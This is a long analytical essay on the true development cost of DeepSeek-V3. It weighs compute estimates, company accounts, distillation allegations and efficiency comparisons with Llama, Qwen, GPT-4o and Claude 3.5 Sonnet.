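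SemiAnalysis also argued that DeepSeek left the compute out of its R1 paper because the number would show that the company had more GPUs than its public account suggested. DeepSeek later reported that R1 used 512 chips and about 5% of V3's GPU-hours. If those figures are right, including them in the original paper would not have revealed any extra GPUs. That doesn't make SemiAnalysis's estimate of 50,000 chips wrong, but it is a reason to want better evidence for it.

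DeepSeek also shares chips and staff with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that created and financed it. High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s, the generation before Hopper, in 2021 and spun DeepSeek off in May 2023. According to SemiAnalysis, the two companies use the chips for trading, research, training and serving customers, and keep them at more than one site. An unknown part of the $1.6 billion is therefore unrelated to language models.

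Lambert's estimate of $500 million a year is not fully independent of SemiAnalysis's. He cites a range of 20,000 to 50,000 chips for DeepSeek's fleet. The low end comes from ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, and the high end from Dylan Patel, the first-named author of the SemiAnalysis article. Agreement between the two estimates therefore adds little evidence for either.

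Lambert's estimate also mixes units. He gives the range in A100 equivalents, meaning the number of A100s that would do the same work, but prices the chips as H100s and gets more than $1 billion. An H100 is about three times as fast as an A100, so 50,000 A100 equivalents are only about 16,000 H100s, which would cost about $475 million at his price. He warned that his estimate was rough because he knew little about business costs in China.

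The accounts of DeepSeek's competitors nevertheless suggest that he had the right order of magnitude. In Epoch AI's breakdown, MiniMax spent $314 million in the first nine months of 2025 and Z.ai spent $312 million in the first six, so spending around $500 million a year was normal for a Chinese AI developer in 2025. DeepSeek may have spent less in 2024, when it had fewer customers to serve and much less public attention.

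One way to decide how much of this spending belongs to V3 is to ask what DeepSeek would have saved if it had never made the model. It would still have owned the servers and employed most of the same people. It would also still have paid to develop multi-head latent attention, a design that greatly reduces the memory a model needs while generating text, because it had already used the design in V2. SemiAnalysis reports that this development took a team several months. By this test, V3's own cost consists of the final run, the experiments and data made specifically for it, and some staff time. With Lambert's multiple for experiments, the computing comes to between $17 million and $28 million, which is 3 to 5 times DeepSeek's figure and less than 2 percent of the $1.6 billion.

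Another way is to spread shared costs over all the models that benefit from them, as accountants do with a factory's overheads. V3's total would include part of the cost of V2's research and some of the idle time, while part of V3's own costs would move to R1 and later models. The result would be higher than $28 million, but nobody outside the company can calculate it, and even careful accountants inside the company might well disagree on the figure.

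### What company accounts show

Lambert had to guess how much computing goes into experiments. A better estimate became possible when MiniMax and Z.ai went public and disclosed what they had spent on R&D compute. In an Epoch AI newsletter that expresses its authors' own views, Denain and Wu compared this spending with the probable cost of the final training runs behind the companies' released models. They also included an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI.

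| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | $5.576 million divided by that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | $58 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $45 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $25 million |

At all three companies, most R&D compute went to something other than the final runs. For every dollar MiniMax spent on final runs, it spent about $3.40 on other research computing. Z.ai spent about $7 and OpenAI more than $9. Lambert's multiple of 2 to 4 fits MiniMax but looks low for the other two, partly because he counted only pre-training experiments.

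The last column shows that V3 would have cost $25 million to $58 million in R&D compute, excluding salaries, if DeepSeek had divided its spending as these companies did. At MiniMax and Z.ai, staff costs equaled 34% and 39% of R&D compute spending in the periods that Epoch AI examined, so including them would raise the range by roughly a third.

These numbers are less certain than they appear, because only the R&D spending of the two Chinese companies comes from accounts. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs by converting Epoch AI's FLOP figure for each model into dollars with the formula given earlier. They assumed a utilisation of mostly 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, and ran the calculation 50,000 times with random values centred on those ranges. Each time, they used the same price and utilisation setting for every model, reasoning that both depend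 more on the market and the period than on the model. An error in either therefore shifts the estimated costs of all of a company's final runs in the same direction and doesn't average out.

Denain and Wu also paired each period of spending with the models released one quarter later, because developers spend money on a model months before they release it. For reinforcement learning, their article gives two different ranges of utilisation, 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The choice of range could matter, since R1-Zero probably ran at 5% or less.

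MiniMax's share is the least certain, because about 40% of its estimated training compute went to one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. Denain and Wu regard that as a lower bound, because they could remove the training of the Hailuo models but not the research behind them.

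Denain and Wu's figures also seem inconsistent with Epoch AI's own breakdown of the same accounts. They put MiniMax's R&D compute at $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025, while Epoch AI puts it at $142 million for only the last nine of those months. Unless MiniMax spent nothing on R&D compute in the last quarter of 2024, one of the figures must be wrong or the two count different things. If spending in that quarter matched the average of the next three, the yearly total would be about $189 million, and final runs would make up about 17% of it.

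Z.ai's figures are similarly odd. Epoch AI estimates that Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute in the first half of 2025, which leaves $33 million of Denain and Wu's $216 million for the second half of 2024. Z.ai's spending may have jumped more than fivefold, but a difference in definitions seems at least as likely. Denain and Wu also note that the disclosed amount covers only what Z.ai paid to outside suppliers. Any research on Z.ai's own hardware would make final training runs a smaller share of its total R&D compute.

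Applying the shares to V3 adds further errors. The shares cover everything a company trained in a year, while V3 was only one of the models DeepSeek was working on. The calculation also divides a cost DeepSeek calculated from its own GPU-hours by shares based on estimated costs. This second error makes little difference for V3. DeepSeek trained V3 mostly on 8-bit numbers, and for such models Denain and Wu use the chip's higher 8-bit peak. The middle of their ranges then gives about $5.6 million, almost exactly DeepSeek's own figure.

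It is also unclear which of the three companies DeepSeek resembled. Denain and Wu reason that a company behind the frontier can copy what has worked for others, skip many experiments and spend more of its compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to test it. DeepSeek was behind the leading American companies in 2024, but it also developed methods of its own, which takes experiments. The size of its fleet suggests that final runs took a low share of its compute. If SemiAnalysis is right that DeepSeek had 10,000 H800s, V3's final run used only about 3% of the hours those chips could supply in a year. Some of the remaining hours went to High-Flyer, customers and other models, but even a modest part of them would allow a great deal of research.

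The strongest conclusion the shares support is that V3's R&D compute probably cost tens of millions of dollars. They make it very unlikely that V3 cost only $5.6 million to develop, and they don't support treating $1.6 billion as the cost of one model.

### Anthropic's filing, and the one DeepSeek has yet to publish

Anthropic disclosed much larger costs in October 2026, when it applied to list its shares in the United States. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) puts compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of the year at $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of this went to R&D and that serving customers accounted for an estimated share of less than a third.

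Press accounts of such filings should be read carefully. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) put the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, or 27% of the compute bill, which agrees with Downing. Kahn also put the cost of computing and infrastructure for research at $9.7 billion, but that exceeds Anthropic's entire compute bill, so it probably includes salaries and other research expenses. Subtracting the $2.4 billion from the compute bill suggests that R&D compute cost closer to $6.5 billion.

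Second-hand estimates of a developer's spending can be inaccurate. Before the filing, Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute and $9.7 billion in total in 2025, and called its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative. The draft prospectus gave $7.33 billion and $12.65 billion, according to Reuters findings summarised in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). Epoch AI's estimates were 7% too low for compute and 23% too low for total spending.

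The draft also helps to test an argument SemiAnalysis made about V3, which was that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and Anthropic would hardly have raised billions from investors if that were all it needed. Anthropic's compute bill in 2025 was three times that of 2024, so the 2024 bill must have been about $2.4 billion. A training run of $30 million to $50 million would be 1% to 2% of that, which shows that the price of a single run is a poor guide to a developer's budget. This percentage is not comparable to the shares of R&D compute in the table above, because the bill also covered serving customers and other models.

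None of these reports separates Anthropic's final runs from its experiments, so its share can't be compared with those of OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. They do suggest that rental prices depend on the length of the contract. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, about half of it under short-term commitments. Anthropic says the short-term capacity costs "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. Two developers could therefore run the same training for the same number of GPU-hours and pay quite different amounts.

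DeepSeek has not yet published comparable accounts, but it may do so soon. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026) says the company has hired the brokerage to prepare a listing on the STAR Market, an exchange for technology companies. In July 2026, *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙*, on the Chinese business site TMTPost, reported that DeepSeek planned to finish its financial statements by the end of December and apply in late 2026 or early 2027. Chinese prospectuses normally cover the last three financial years, so DeepSeek's should include 2024, the year it released V3. The prospectus could show how much DeepSeek spent on chips, staff and research, but probably not how much of that spending went to V3.

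### Why count only the final run?

The omissions are serious when estimating what DeepSeek paid to develop V3, but they matter much less when judging whether its training method is efficient. An efficient method produces a better model from the same amount of compute, so the right quantity to compare is the compute used in the final run. Failed experiments add to the cost of finding a method but don't change how efficient it is.

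Including research costs would also make comparisons between developers less fair, because hardly any developers disclose them for individual models. The 30.84 million GPU-hours that Simon Willison quoted for Llama 3.1 405B leave out Meta's experiments too. Adding an estimate for DeepSeek's research but none for Meta's would understate the difference between the two training runs.

The cost of the final run also indicates roughly what others would pay to repeat the result once they know the method. Denain and Wu argue that if most of the money for a model goes into exploration, a competitor who learns what works can reproduce it for a fraction of the original cost. Lambert criticizes the dollar figure but accepts a version of this argument, writing that DeepSeek's cost figures would be true at face value if the company had released V3 with its full training data and code.

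DeepSeek published the weights and a detailed report, but other teams would still have to assemble the data and rebuild much of the software. Lambert thought that for now these teams would have to hire expensive people to solve the same problems again, but that within a few years it would become possible to train a model as good as V3 for about $5.5 million.

One weakness of counting only the final run is that a developer can make that run cheaper by spending more beforehand, on experiments that find better settings or on data work that leaves fewer useless tokens to train on. A company that spends $50 million on preparation and $5 million on the final run may report a far more impressive number than one that spends $10 million on preparation and $20 million on the final run, even though it spent nearly twice as much in total. The $5 million run is still better for anyone who can copy the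 finished recipe and data, but it is the more expensive way to get a model for a company that has to find its own recipe.

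## Does learning from other models hide part of the cost?

A developer can also make a final training run cheaper by drawing on models that already exist. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher a large set of questions, discards the bad answers and trains the student to predict the good ones token by token. The student can pick up a way of solving problems that the teacher's developer found through long and expensive experiments. The accounts of the student's developer show only the price of the answers and the extra training, not the cost of those experiments.

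The number of answers taken from another model can be small. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a November 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these examples to further train a 72-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is being able to reuse the result of one expensive query many times.

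Distillation can improve the model a developer gets from a given number of GPU-hours, which can make the training method look more efficient than it is. It doesn't cast doubt on V3's GPU-hours, because a chip takes the same time to process a token whether a person or a model wrote it.

### V3 learned from an earlier R1

DeepSeek openly distilled its own models into V3. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the company's engineers fine-tuned V3 on 1.5 million examples. For mathematics, programming and logic, they drew on "an internal DeepSeek-R1 model", whose answers were accurate but too long and poorly formatted. They therefore trained a specialist model for each field to check its work as R1 did but answer more briefly, and used these models to generate the examples for V3. For creative writing, role play and simple questions, the older model V2.5 generated the answers and people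 checked them.

The cost table has no line for training the internal R1 model, the specialists or V2.5. Its only entry for post-training is 5,000 GPU-hours, which may not include generating the 1.5 million examples. DeepSeek later reported 5,000 GPU-hours just for generating R1's roughly 800,000 examples, so V3's entry probably covers little more than the training itself.

DeepSeek measured the benefit of this teaching on V2.5. Adding the R1-based examples raised its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, from 31.1% to 37.4%, and its score on the mathematics test MATH-500 from 74.6% to 83.2%. Its mathematics answers also became almost twice as long. The report has no such comparison for V3, but DeepSeek credits distillation from R1 for V3's large lead in mathematics over other models that answer without long reasoning. The $5.576 million therefore doesn't cover everything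 that produced V3's scores. Scores for the base model don't have this problem, because DeepSeek tested it before post-training.

The missing cost of the teacher, an earlier R1, is unknown. DeepSeek's $294,000 figure is for the R1 it released in January 2025, which cannot have been the teacher because V3's data came first. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the engineers reused part of V3's fine-tuning data to train that model and had V3 rewrite some of its other examples. If the earlier R1 cost about as much to train, it would add around 5% to V3's bill, not counting any experiments. The addition could be larger if DeepSeek had to pre-train a new base model for it, but the company could have used one it already had.

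### What critics allege about rival models

The more contentious question is whether DeepSeek also learned from American models, whose developers had spent far more than DeepSeek. The Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* reports that OpenAI accused the company of improperly distilling OpenAI's data soon after R1's release in January 2025. The Cipher Brief's *China's DeepSeek Breakthrough and What It Means for National Security* reports that OpenAI and Microsoft began looking into whether DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models to develop its own. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, also accused DeepSeek of distillation and said it may have been intellectual property theft. Microsoft meanwhile offered R1 to its own cloud customers.

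DeepSeek answered in September 2025, in documents released with the *Nature* paper on R1. Its researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models, Scientific American reported. The paper's supplement separately addresses the pre-training of V3's base model, on which R1 is built. As quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek wrote that it used only "plain web pages and e-books" for pre-training, without any synthetic data. It admitted that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI models, from which the base model may have learned indirectly, but said it had not intentionally included such answers in the cooldown, the last phase of pre-training.

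The best support for the denial is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, with no stage of imitating example answers. It could therefore have learned from rivals' reasoning only through its base model. According to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the finished R1 solved 79.8% of the 2024 AIME problems, barely more than R1-Zero's 77.9%. If that account is accurate, DeepSeek achieved nearly all of R1's ability on this test without needing anyone's worked solutions.

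Outsiders can't check DeepSeek's account against its training data, which the company has not published. Stanford CRFM gave DeepSeek no credit for disclosing how it acquired its data, partly because it had not fully explained where the data for turning V3 into R1 came from. Two researchers quoted by Scientific American still found the denial credible. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called it "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, could not be completely sure, but thought other laboratories' replication attempts suggested that DeepSeek's recipe was good enough without OpenAI's examples.

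The admission about web pages still matters, because R1's reinforcement learning built on what V3's base model could already solve. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* pointed out that the base model may have been a good starting point partly because its web data contained other models' outputs. If so, DeepSeek benefited from OpenAI's work without paying for it. But other developers who trained on the web at the same time got the same benefit, so it can't easily explain why V3 would be cheaper than their models. It could explain part of V3's advantage over models trained before such outputs were common online.

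New allegations followed in February 2026. OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to the law and policy site Just Security. Anthropic said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had together used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic's figures are evidence that the companies collected answers, but they don't show which models DeepSeek trained on those answers, or whether V3 was one of them.

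The American government made that connection on 8 September 2026, in a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) on Chinese companies' use of distillation. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had run an organised campaign since at least late 2024 and used the results to train both R1 and V3. They called the $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out "the true cost of the data acquired through extensive malicious distillation".

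The agencies' list of teacher models does not fit this charge well. Eight of the twelve American models on it came out after both V3 and R1: Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1, two previews of Gemini 2.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The agencies date the distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not appear until August and September 2025. DeepSeek updated V3 and R1 during 2025, so the agencies may mean later versions. But the $5.576 million figure is for the December 2024 version of V3, and of the listed models only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were clearly available in time to be used in its training. The list also includes a "GPT-4 Mini" and a "GPT-4 Nano", which are not exact product names. The agencies may have unpublished evidence, but their published evidence is much stronger on DeepSeek's conduct in 2025 than on the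 model whose cost they dispute.

China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and attributed the country's progress to self-reliance (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). This general denial does not address the data behind V3 or R1.

American officials had already raised distillation in private with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July and warned that some of it could amount to theft of intellectual property, according to AsiaOne's Reuters report of 17 November 2026. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It said it was open to acting against theft but made no concrete commitments, according to an American official. The official added that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and called it one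 factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously and about Chinese models in general, so their accounts can't settle how DeepSeek trained V3.

### Who should pay for the teacher?

Even if everyone agreed on the facts, they could still disagree about the cost. Suppose a company spends $100 million developing a teacher. A second company buys 5 billion tokens of its answers at $4 per million tokens, which just covers the cost of running the teacher, and pays $20,000. It then spends $6 million on training a student. The student's cost depends on how much of the teacher's $100 million it has to carry, and a share in proportion to use depends on what else the teacher does:

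| Share of the teacher's development cost | Teacher writes 10 trillion tokens in all, mostly for customers | Teacher writes 10 billion tokens in all, mostly for training models |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6.02 million | $6.02 million |
| In proportion to use | $6.07 million | $56.02 million |
| All of it | $106.02 million | $106.02 million |

If the teacher is a popular commercial model, the student uses only 0.05% of its output, so a proportional share of the teacher's cost adds $50,000. If a company builds the teacher mainly to produce training data, the student uses half the output and is assigned half the cost. DeepSeek's internal R1 was probably closer to the second case, since the company had not released it as a finished product when it used R1 to train V3.

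The right row depends on what the number is for. A company that wants to know what it must spend to match an existing model should use the first row, because the teacher's development has already been paid for and the follower pays only for access. A proportional share is useful for dividing a bill among users, such as several models within one company, but it doesn't show what a follower or a pioneer would need to spend.

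The first company to reach a new capability has no teacher model to learn from, so $6 million is far too low an estimate of its cost. But $106 million, which includes the full cost of the teacher, may be too high, because the teacher might be much better than the student. A company aiming only for the student's level could perhaps get there with $30 million of extra experiments and human-written solutions, for a total of about $36 million. Including the teacher's full cost gives an upper limit, provided that the teacher's developer did not itself rely on someone else's model.

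Full charging also counts the same spending more than once when people add up costs for several models. If three companies each train such a student, their combined cost under full charging is $318 million, although the three companies and the teacher's developer together spent only $118 million. Double counting would also occur if someone charged V3 with the whole cost of an R1 model and then charged R1 with the whole cost of V3.

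The agencies mix the two questions when they criticize the $5.6 million figure. They write that the six Chinese companies they accuse extracted "billions of tokens" in total. Even if DeepSeek had bought 10 billion tokens for V3 alone, at an assumed $10 per million, it would have paid $100,000, less than 2% of its stated cost. The agencies also describe shared subscriptions bought in bulk, which would make the answers even cheaper. The missing "true cost" is large only if it includes part of what OpenAI or others spent on their models, and the agencies give no figure for that. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) also noted that the agencies offered no independent cost accounting. Their criticism could still be right about what a pioneer would have had to spend, if rivals' answers made a real difference to V3.

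Any rule for counting the teacher model's cost has to apply to American developers as well. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that some prominent ones now build products on top of Chinese open models. A developer who starts from another company's finished weights skips the pre-training and some of the research, so its spending can understate the original developer's cost by even more than spending on a distilled model does.

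A developer that trains on a stronger model's outputs also keeps its costs low only as long as it has access to such a model. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, argued in an April 2026 memo that foreign companies relying on distillation would be in a weak position as American developers got better at detecting and blocking it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Shanghai researchers who trained on o1's answers similarly warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

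## How much cheaper was it than comparable models?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not disclose the training costs of V3's closest rivals. Meta published the GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, so the most careful comparisons start with that model. Meta released it in July 2024, five months before V3.

### Eleven to one against Llama

Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a web page that reproduces Meta's description of its models, confirms the figure of 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours that Willison used to calculate his ratio of 11 to 1. Comparing arithmetic operations instead of GPU-hours gives almost the same ratio. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) puts pre-training at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 11.5 times the 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP that V3 needed.

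Nearly all of this gap comes from the number of active parameters. Llama is a dense model, so every token passes through all 405 billion parameters, 10.9 times V3's 37 billion. Llama was also trained on 5% more tokens. Chip speed made no difference. Llama's FLOP divided by its GPU-hours gives 342 trillion FLOP per second per chip, and V3's pre-training averaged 343 trillion. The H800 and the H100 have the same peak speed, so their GPU-hours are comparable.

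The two totals may not cover the same work. Meta's engineers measured 400 trillion FLOP per second per chip in the main stage of training, and at that speed pre-training would have taken 26.4 million GPU-hours. The other 4.4 million presumably went to later stages and to interruptions, of which Meta recorded 466 in 54 days. DeepSeek's total may exclude interruptions. Comparing only pre-training at the measured speeds would lower the ratio to about 10.

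Ratios in dollars are much less stable. At $2 per GPU-hour, Llama's run cost $61.7 million, which is again 11 times V3's cost. But Tom's Hardware reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the cost of Meta's latest flagship, presumably the same model, at $170 million, or $5.51 per GPU-hour. That is 30 times DeepSeek's $5.576 million, and the extra factor of almost three comes entirely from the higher price per GPU-hour.

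An 11-fold saving would mean little if V3 were much worse than Llama. DeepSeek tested both base models, before post-training, on 32 benchmarks with the same settings. V3 scored higher on 20 and Llama on 6. The other 6 were ties, which DeepSeek defines as gaps of up to 0.3 points. V3's largest leads were in mathematics, programming and Chinese. On the mathematics test MATH, for example, V3 scored 61.6% and Llama scored 49.0%.

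Llama was better at reading comprehension and slightly better on the Pile, a test of how well a model predicts ordinary text, where it scored 0.542 bits per byte to V3's 0.548 (lower is better). Pre-training directly improves prediction, so by that measure V3 only matched Llama, though doing so with an eleventh of the computing is still a large saving. V3's leads on other tests may be partly due to a different mix of training data.

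### Was Llama a fair baseline?

Meta wasn't trying to build the cheapest possible model of Llama's quality. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the team chose a dense design over a mixture of experts "to maximize training stability", and kept post-training simple because more complex methods are harder to scale. It also used the 405B model to improve its smaller models. Willison noted at the release that Meta had changed its licence so that other developers could use Llama's outputs to improve their own models. Part of the 30.84 million GPU-hours therefore went towards a model for improving other models.

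The dense design also has an advantage for users. Meta compressed the 405B model to 8-bit numbers so that it could run on a single server. At that precision, V3's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes, which is more than the 640 gigabytes on a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. DeepSeek concedes in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* that the recommended setup for running V3 might be a burden for small teams.

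Still, Llama was a sensible size for a dense model. Meta's researchers trained many small models to work out the best use of their compute budget, and the results pointed to 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what they chose. The 11-to-1 ratio is therefore a fair comparison with a carefully sized dense model from a rich company.

Llama is a poor guide to what the best available methods could do, because a dense model trained with much less compute already existed. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 72B in September 2024, and Epoch AI puts its training compute at 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth of Llama's. In DeepSeek's 32 tests, Qwen's base model beat Llama's on 14 and lost on 15. It was much worse at recalling facts and predicting text, but better at mathematics and Chinese.

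V3 used 2.4 times less compute than Qwen and beat it on 29 of the 32 tests. That is a good result, but less striking than the headline figure of 11 times less compute than Llama. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) uses the comparison with Llama as a case study and infers that better algorithms could keep improving models even if progress in computing stopped. The inference may be right, but the Llama ratio exaggerates the support for it, since Qwen had already closed much of the gap with a dense design.

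### Rivals with secret costs

Many comparisons used OpenAI's models instead, whose reported costs are often little more than rumour. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI does not disclose what GPT-4 cost, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, put it at "more than" $100 million. Stanford HAI, the institute behind the AI Index, estimated $78 million. *LLMs4All* (2025), an academic review, gives $50 million to $100 million and calls GPT-4 comparable to V3. Depending on the figure used, V3 was 9, 14 or more than 18 times cheaper.

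The figures may differ partly because they cover different things. Epoch AI estimates the cost of a model in three ways: hardware depreciation plus energy, the price of renting the same chips in the cloud, and the full cost of development, including staff and experiments. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) puts hardware at only 47% to 64% of the full development cost for the models it examines. Altman did not say what his figure included.

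The ratio is much lower in compute than in dollars. Epoch AI estimates from the hardware and the length of the run that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, 6.4 times as many as DeepSeek's V3. OpenAI almost certainly used an older generation of chips, on which each operation cost more, so part of the difference in dollars comes from Nvidia's progress rather than DeepSeek's. GPT-4 was also 21 months old when V3 came out, and clearly weaker.

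GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, is closer to V3 in quality. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) compares V3's cost with "approximately $100M" for GPT-4o. OpenAI has never published such a figure, and it seems to come from Altman's remark about GPT-4. In its breakdown of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumes that training GPT-4o took between 1 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. On that assumption, V3 would have needed 3 to 15 times less compute.

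Epoch AI's list of large models also gives single estimates of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o and 3.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Dividing either by V3's total gives about 11 again, but this doesn't confirm the earlier result, because Epoch AI had no training details for these two models and inferred their compute from their benchmark scores. It fitted a curve to models with known compute, all at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, and read off the compute typical of such scores. The estimates therefore depend on the assumption that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are typically efficient, when the dispute is about efficiency.

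Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute it knew and found that the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For V3's predecessor, DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. If the method overestimated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's compute by the same factor, Anthropic used only 2.4 times as much compute as DeepSeek used for V3.

### Was the saving on trend?

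Amodei could have settled the comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since he knows what it cost. In his January 2025 essay, however, he went no further than "a few $10M's", adding only that no larger or more expensive model had been involved in its training. His argument that V3 was "on-trend at best and probably not even that" has three steps:

1. The cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year, through better algorithms, better use of chips and better chips. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier, so an equally good model should by then have cost 3 to 4 times less.
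2. V3 is worse than Sonnet by a factor of about 2 on the scaling curve, which relates training cost to quality. In other words, half of Sonnet's budget would have been enough to reach V3's level with Sonnet's methods.
3. Taking 4 for the first step and multiplying by 2, V3 should have cost about 8 times less than Sonnet even without any breakthrough.

The reasoning is sound, but V3's cost exactly matches the trend's 8-fold saving on Sonnet only if Sonnet cost $44.6 million, and "a few" tens of millions could be more or less than that.

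The first step also slightly favors his own case. He counts the 9 to 12 months from Sonnet's training to the time of writing, but V3 was trained in November and December, so by his own account the two runs were 7 to 10 months apart. If costs fall fourfold a year, they would fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 over that period. Doubling that factor to account for V3's lower quality means a training cost 4.5 to 6.3 times lower would be normal.

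| If Sonnet cost | V3 was cheaper by a factor of | If 8 is on trend | If 4.5 to 6.3 is on trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 3.6 | Well behind trend | Behind trend |
| $30 million | 5.4 | Behind trend | On trend |
| $50 million | 9.0 | Slightly ahead of trend | Ahead of trend |

All three costs are reasonable readings of what Amodei wrote, and each leads to a different verdict. Anthropic was no more precise about its next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it said cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" in a note published by Willison (2025). Epoch AI calculated that such a phrase is compatible with 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a ninefold range.

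The fourfold rate, which was a guess, matters as much as the missing cost. In 2020, Amodei's own team estimated a 1.68-fold gain a year from algorithms alone. At that rate, a full year of progress and the factor of 2 for quality would explain only a 3.4-fold saving, and V3 would be ahead of trend at all three prices. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it paid the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for renting chips. If Sonnet cost $30 million at $4 an hour, its run took 7.5 million GPU-hours, only 2.7 times as many as V3's.

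Amodei also had reasons to play V3 down. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and raises billions of dollars on the understanding that leading models are expensive. The essay's stated purpose was to defend American limits on chip exports to China, which would look less useful if a Chinese company could match American models with a small fraction of the computing power. He did praise V3's engineering and accept that it had cost "a good deal less" than its American rivals, but he chose not to publish the number that would have let readers check his conclusion.

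Parts of Amodei's case don't depend on what Sonnet cost. His objection to comparing $6 million with American companies' billions holds either way, and we should expect some saving simply because V3 came later. SemiAnalysis made the same point about GPT-4o, calling May 2024 "another lifetime ago" in algorithmic improvements. It also used a fourfold annual rate of improvement, though for algorithms alone. SemiAnalysis gave no source for its own figure for Sonnet's cost, which may simply repeat Amodei's.

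Amodei's test gives a very different answer when applied to Llama, whose compute is public. Even if Meta had trained Llama a full year before V3, a fourfold annual fall would explain only a fourfold saving. V3's saving was 11-fold, with equal or better quality, so either V3 was far ahead of the trend or Llama was well behind it.

There is good evidence that Llama was behind. Qwen roughly matched it a few months later with a fifth of the compute. Llama also took 1.8 times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, a model 16 months older that Meta described as comparable in quality. But V3 still saved more compute than the trend predicts. Qwen, which is three months older, took 2.4 times as much compute as V3 and was the weaker model, while three months of progress at the fourfold annual rate would explain only a factor of 1.4.

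### Was V3 as good as its rivals?

The second step of Amodei's argument, that V3 was worse than Sonnet by a factor of 2, is a judgement about quality, and he gave no scores to support it. DeepSeek's report compares the finished V3 with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 benchmarks. V3 beat GPT-4o on 20 of them and Sonnet on 16, although several of its leads over Sonnet were less than a point.

The table below has every benchmark on which V3 trailed either model, followed by three of its largest leads:

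| Benchmark | What it tests | V3 | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 24.9 | 38.2 | 28.4 |
| FRAMES | Questions about long texts | 73.3 | 80.5 | 72.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 42.0 | 38.8 | 50.8 |
| Aider-Edit | Editing code | 79.7 | 72.9 | 84.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 59.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 |
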